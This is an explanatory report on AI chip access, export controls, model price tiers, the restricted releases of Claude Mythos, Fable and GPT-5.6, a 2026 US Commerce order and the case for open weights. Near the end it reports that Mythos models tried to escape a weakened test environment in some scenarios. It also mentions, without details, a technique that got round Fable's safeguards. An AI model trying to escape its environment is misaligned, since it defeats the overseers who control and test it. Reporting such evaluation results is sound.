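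By Epoch AI's conversion, 4,000 of these chips are about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. If they achieved 20 to 60 percent of their peak speed, the run used between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, two months would cost around $29 million. This estimate excludes experiments and the salaries of about 300 scientists.

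Mistral reported in October 2026 that a preliminary version of the model scored 62 percent on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks. It listed 61 percent for GLM-5.3, 57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 51 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Franzen cautions that scores depend on the software around the model, and that the public leaderboard, which uses the best published setup for each model, shows different results. Mistral was still training the model with reinforcement learning and planned to publish the parameters on 27 October under its own licence.

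Mistral's training run shows that a company with a few thousand modern chips can build a model that competes with good open-weight ones. It is much weaker evidence that such a company can compete with the leading closed models, because Mistral's comparison included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### The effect of chip export controls

Chinese developers also have trouble getting the most advanced AI chips, because the United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022 and Chinese manufacturers can't yet make enough chips of the same quality. Chinese companies have partly got around the restrictions by renting foreign data centres, and some have used smuggled chips. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total compute had stayed roughly the same.

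Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to provide Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Constantin, summarising the Reuters report, says Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented foreign chips. If it lost all access to them, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

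Zhipu AI has switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Even so, one of Reuters' sources thought the new rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. These forecasts come from unnamed people, were made when the rule was a week old, and don't separate the rule's effect from that of the safeguards against distillation.

Export controls also limit how much a company can earn, because it needs chips to serve customers as well as to train models. China's six leading AI companies have about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Low prices and weaker demand may explain part of this difference, but the lower revenue still leaves the Chinese companies with less money for their next training run. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief executive, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.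 Epoch AI expects it not to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less certain about the longer term because China may catch up in making chips.

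## Which models the public can use (2023–2026)

A lab that can't serve its best model to everyone has to decide who gets it. In 2023 OpenAI offered GPT-4 to people who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT and the older GPT-3.5 to everyone else. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each sold four models, the most expensive costing 80 times as much per token as the cheapest, and each reserved some versions for customers it had vetted.

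### From sizes to price tiers

When OpenAI sold four versions of GPT-3 in 2020, each name stood for one model. In March 2024, Anthropic named its small, medium and large Claude 3 models Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and it has since reused those names for newer models. Claude 3 Opus cost $75 per million output tokens, according to ClaudeFast's *Every Claude Model*. The versions from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 cost $25, and Opus 5.5 costs $20. A customer can tell from the name roughly how a model compares in price, speed and ability with the others on sale at the time, but not how large it is.

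In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each added a tier above their previous best. Anthropic put Fable, and its restricted twin Mythos, above Opus. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family had three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and with GPT-6 the company added a fourth, Astra, at the top.

Prices fell much faster for the cheapest models than for the most expensive ones. In July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and that of Terra by 20 percent. The company's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits improvements to the models, the software that runs them and the tools around them. At Anthropic, Fable 5 cost ten times as much per output token as Haiku 4.5. Of their successors, Fable 5.2 costs eighty times as much as Haiku 5.5.

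### What Anthropic and OpenAI sell

The prices below are standard rates as of late November 2026, in dollars per million tokens. They come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and an OpenAI help page.

| Model | Intended use | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Demanding reasoning and long independent tasks | 8 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Long-running programming and office work | 4 | 20 |
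| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Everyday work at higher speed | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Large volumes of simple requests | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | The hardest projects | 8 | 40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Everyday work | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | A cheaper tier below Sol | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | The cheapest tier | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Haiku costs five times as much when a prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform*.

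Any paying developer can use either company's top model. OpenAI also offers Astra in ChatGPT Work and Codex to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). People on the free plan get less access. In July, OpenAI let them use Terra in those two products, but not Sol.

Astra and Fable 5.2 cost the same, as did their predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, at $10 and $50. Willison (2026) points out in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that both companies then cut the price by a fifth. Competition probably explains the matching prices better than equal running costs do, which is one more reason not to infer a model's size from its price. OpenAI also varies Astra's price by how long the customer will wait. Output costs $24 per million tokens for a background request that may take eight hours, and $120 in the "Ultrafast" mode.

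A model with a higher price per token can cost less to use. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent at high effort, compared with 45.5 percent for Opus 5.5, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). At lower effort, Fable matched Opus's score for about half the cost, evidently because it used far fewer tokens, though each one costs twice as much.

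Anthropic gives its customers conflicting advice about which model to use. *Claude models explained* recommends starting with the most intelligent model on general sale and adjusting the effort setting, while *Models overview* recommends Opus 5.5 for most work and Fable only where Opus falls short. Mowshowitz (2026) supports the second recommendation in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, arguing that Fable is not appreciably better than Opus for most purposes.

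Customers can also combine tiers. In Anthropic's "advisor" arrangement, a cheaper model does the work and a stronger one checks its plans. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as adviser scored within 10 percent of Fable 5 alone, at 63 percent of the price. OpenAI suggests a similar arrangement in which Sol makes the plan and Luna writes and tests the code.

Neither company explains in these product guides how it made its smaller models. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed Fable 5's parameter count, design or training methods either. One small clue is the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists as January 2026 for Fable 5 and May 2026 for Opus 5. Opus 5 was therefore trained on text that Fable 5 was not, so it cannot simply be a trimmed copy of Fable 5, although Fable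 5's outputs may have been used to train it.

Anthropic describes Fable as one of its "larger models" when comparing it with Opus. The public can therefore buy access to the largest Claude model that outsiders know of, and the claim that labs sell only smaller derivatives is currently wrong for Anthropic. OpenAI has not said whether Astra is larger than Sol.

### Google, Meta and the open-weight developers

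Google's current model family is Gemini 4, which includes Carbon and Argon. Google named Gemini 1.5 Pro as the teacher of the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is more than its two main rivals have disclosed about the origins of their cheaper commercial models.

Meta fits the common account best. It used Llama 4 Behemoth as a teacher model to train Scout and Maverick, then published those two models and never released Behemoth.

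Most other open-weight developers publish their large models too. Anyone can download DeepSeek's V4 Pro or Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the largest models with a publicly known size. The download is free, but few people own enough chips to run such a model, so most users pay a company to run it.

Alibaba published the Qwen3 teachers as well as their students. But in mid-November 2026 it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the parameters, Bloomberg reported. Evidently, an open-weight developer can start to withhold its best model when it would rather sell that model than publish it.

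### Claude Mythos from February to June 2026

Anthropic decided to let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card, a technical document the company published with it. It officially announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, which gave access to a small group of organisations including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

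Anthropic said it limited the release of Mythos because the model might power cyberattacks if software makers couldn't first test it against their own defences (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), thought the restriction necessary.

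Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and it was much stronger than the best Claude on sale. WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, lists the main scores from the system card, in percent:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 80.8 | 93.9 |
| USAMO 2026 (a mathematics olympiad) | 42.3 | 97.6 |

Claude Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.6. Even approved customers could use it only if their cloud provider had put them on a list. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software got priority because hundreds of millions of people depend on their code.

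Anthropic said at the time that it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but eventually wanted customers to be able to use models of this class safely. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, the company released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly.

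Both models cost 60 percent less than the preview, at $10 and $50. Anthropic had held a model much stronger than its public ones for 105 days, from the first internal use to general sale.

### The order of 12 June

The public version was available for three days. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees without US citizenship. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, arguing that the order's scope left it no choice. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

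The government did not publish the order or its reasons for it. Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), Amazon had reportedly described such a technique to the administration, which worried that China might get access to Mythos.

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had unlocked the model's hacking abilities in only one instance. It believed the same technique would get similar results from other public models, including GPT-5.5, which the government had not acted against. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and open procedure.

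The likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about selling chips to particular Chinese buyers. It had never before used one to cut off all foreigners, including those in the United States.

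Some observers suspected a grudge, because in February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its Pentagon contract. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to the company, writing that it had described its product as a munition in every press release and that a government had eventually believed it.

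The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of the two models no longer required a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

Version 5.1 followed at the start of September at the same basic price, but with a 75 percent discount on text the model had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November. Fable and Mythos are still one underlying model with different safeguards, but Anthropic has widened access to Mythos. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research are invited to apply for it through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude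 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The main difference between the two products is that only Fable has classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and can refuse them. This is good evidence that Anthropic restricts what people may do with its strongest model, but no evidence that it sells the public a smaller one.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

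The preview began on 26 June. The government approved customers one by one, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the criteria were not public. The administration reportedly wanted its intelligence agencies to find threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the technology.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI gave only approved organisations access to Sol, Terra and Luna, including versions with looser safeguards. With GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI had released the smaller models to the public first, but this time it restricted the smaller ones too. It promised general access within weeks, and by 30 July even people on its free plan could use Terra.

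Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. An executive order earlier that month had directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access. But OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after officials showed what they could do to a company by order, so it may not have felt free to refuse.

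OpenAI now also has restricted versions. Its price list includes GPT-6 Cyber, at $20 and $100 per million tokens, and GPT-6 Rosalind for the life sciences, at $10 and $50. Both are only for customers in its "Trusted Access" programmes. Rosalind costs the same as GPT-6 Astra. That would be consistent with the two being a single model with different safeguards, as at Anthropic, but the price list gives no details of how either was made.

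### Models the public has not seen

Mythos showed that a laboratory can use a much better model for months before customers can buy it. Several mathematical results of 2026 also suggest this. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported. In October Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which gives a much faster method for a classic logic problem. An internal Claude model had found the core of the method on 16 October without human input.

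Smaller examples come from routine testing. Before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

A famous proof by an internal model is poor evidence that a lab has much larger models than the ones it releases. More reinforcement learning can make an internal model stronger than a public one without making it larger. A lab can also let a model think for much longer, or make thousands of attempts, on a problem that no customer would pay to have solved.

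It also gives little idea of the delay. Fable 5.2 went on sale 24 days after the internal Claude model made its discovery in October. The internal model may have been an early copy of Fable 5.2, or a model that Anthropic still hasn't released. Mythos took 105 days to reach the public, including two months in which Anthropic deliberately held it back.

Some larger models probably exist in private, such as the two largest Grok models that xAI had in training in April 2026. Elon Musk announced their sizes publicly, though, and they were still in training, so they are not examples of finished models that a company has decided to keep private.

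### Why laboratories hold models back

Misuse is the best documented reason. Anthropic gave it in April, before any official had intervened, and acted on it by limiting Mythos to defenders and later putting classifiers on Fable. A company also gains when people believe its product is dangerously powerful, as Girnus suggested. But Anthropic turned away paying customers for nine weeks, and the thousands of vulnerabilities Mythos found were a real cause for concern.

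Government pressure is also documented, at least for June. Nobody could use Fable 5 for 18 days because of the order, and OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to, as the company said when it announced the models. Neither case is evidence of pressure before Anthropic's decision in April.

A shortage of chips partly explains how Anthropic released Fable 5. The company limited subscribers' access until it had enough capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Capacity may also have influenced the April decision, though this is an inference because Anthropic never gave it as a reason. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens, which suggests that it was expensive to run or that Anthropic had few chips to spare for it. The price fell by 60 percent when the public version arrived. Even if Anthropic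 had thought the model safe, it could hardly have served everyone then.

Price usually limits the use of a model without any formal restriction. Anyone may buy Fable 5.2, but it costs twice as much as Opus 5.5, so most people will use it only for hard problems. Labs less often withdraw a model because of its cost. OpenAI cited cost when it removed GPT-4.5 from its API in 2025. Claude 3.5 Opus was never released, and outsiders can only guess why.

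Fear of copying is a more speculative explanation for why labs withhold models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused rivals of training on their models' answers and have made this harder to do. Withholding a model prevents it completely, because rivals can't train on answers from a model they can't query. But neither company has said that it delayed a model for this reason, and Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale while it was complaining about copying. The White House reportedly worried about China's access to Mythos's abilities, which is a separate problem from copying.

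The laboratories also use their best models for their own research. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of its production software, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent, and had run experiments that made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. OpenAI was also selling Sol at the time, so it didn't have to choose between using the model itself and releasing it. A laboratory might still keep a model private for a while to get ahead of its rivals, or because it needs the chips for experiments, but nobody has documented such a decision. Anthropic's staff had Mythos for six weeks before anyone else did, but testing a new model takes time anyway.

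### Objections to restricted release

Restricted release first benefits organisations that are already powerful. The partners in Project Glasswing included some of the largest companies in the world, and small businesses that ran the same vulnerable software had to wait for them to fix it. Organisations outside the US may have been worse off. *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), an unofficial guide from mythos.one, reports that only US organisations could get Mythos 5.1 as of September.

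The usual reply is that large companies and open-source maintainers write the software everyone else uses, so when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, small businesses get the repair too. That is a good argument for giving defenders a few weeks' lead in cybersecurity, but it doesn't cover Mythos's other abilities. A bank with access in April also had a model far better at programming and mathematics than any its competitors could buy, which no security purpose required.

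Outside researchers have a different complaint, that they can't study the systems that matter most. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 tried to escape from a deliberately weakened test environment in about 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1. An academic without access to Mythos can't verify these figures. Fable helps somewhat, because it is the same underlying model and anyone can question it at length. But its classifiers block the abilities that a misuse researcher would want to measure, and no outsider can examine the parameters.

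Anthropic has partly addressed this by giving some outside evaluators more access. In October 2026 it announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would have access much like its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. This considerably improves METR's access, but the arrangement doesn't cover most researchers, who work elsewhere.

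The objection about power is harder to answer, because two or three companies decide who may use an unusually capable tool. In June 2026, officials made that decision for them without publishing their criteria. Just Security argued that secret orders to single companies leave both the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Anthropic proposed a procedure set by law, which would answer much of this criticism of the government but would not by itself limit what the companies do with models they keep to themselves.

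Defenders of restricted release can point out that the restrictions have been short. The public waited nine weeks for Fable 5 and less than five for GPT-5.6. In its April announcement, Anthropic said it expected abilities like those of Mythos to spread before long, and a company can't dominate others for years with a lead of a few months. This argument is weaker if the model speeds up the company's own research, because the company could then use each lead to build the next one. The argument also assumes that companies will keep releasing their best models.

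### The case for and against open weights

Publishing the parameters would meet many of these objections. Researchers could study the model directly, foreign companies would have the same access as American ones, and no government could switch the model off. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it in one evening in June, whereas people who had downloaded a model could have kept using it.

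Mistral argues that cybersecurity defenders can't rely entirely on closed models, Franzen reports, because the safeguards may refuse legitimate work. A programmer who scans code for flaws asks many of the same questions as an attacker. With an open-weight model, a security team doesn't depend on a provider's changing rules, and it can run the model on its own computers without sending out sensitive code. Open weights also let a company train a model further on its own data. OpenAI no longer offers new customers this kind of training for its own models.

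The main argument against open weights is that publication can't be undone. When someone finds a way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic can repair the classifiers or, in the extreme case, shut the model down. It could do neither once people had downloaded the model. Anyone with the parameters could also run the model without the classifiers. Since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, publishing Fable's parameters would give everyone Mythos.

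Developers of open models can at least test them before publishing the parameters. Mistral made Large 4 available online on 6 October 2026 and planned to release its parameters three weeks later, after developers, security experts and government authorities had tried it. Three weeks is little time to discover what a new model can do, but the delay gives defenders some of the warning that Project Glasswing gave, on a fixed schedule.

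The benefit of restricting a closed model depends on how soon an open one catches up. Open-weight models trail by four to six months, so software makers who got Mythos in April could expect attackers to have a similar model, without classifiers, between August and October. That delay is useful if defenders repair their software in time. It does much less against dangers that nobody can repair in a few months, such as help with making biological weapons, and the case against publishing the parameters is much stronger for such dangers than for hacking.
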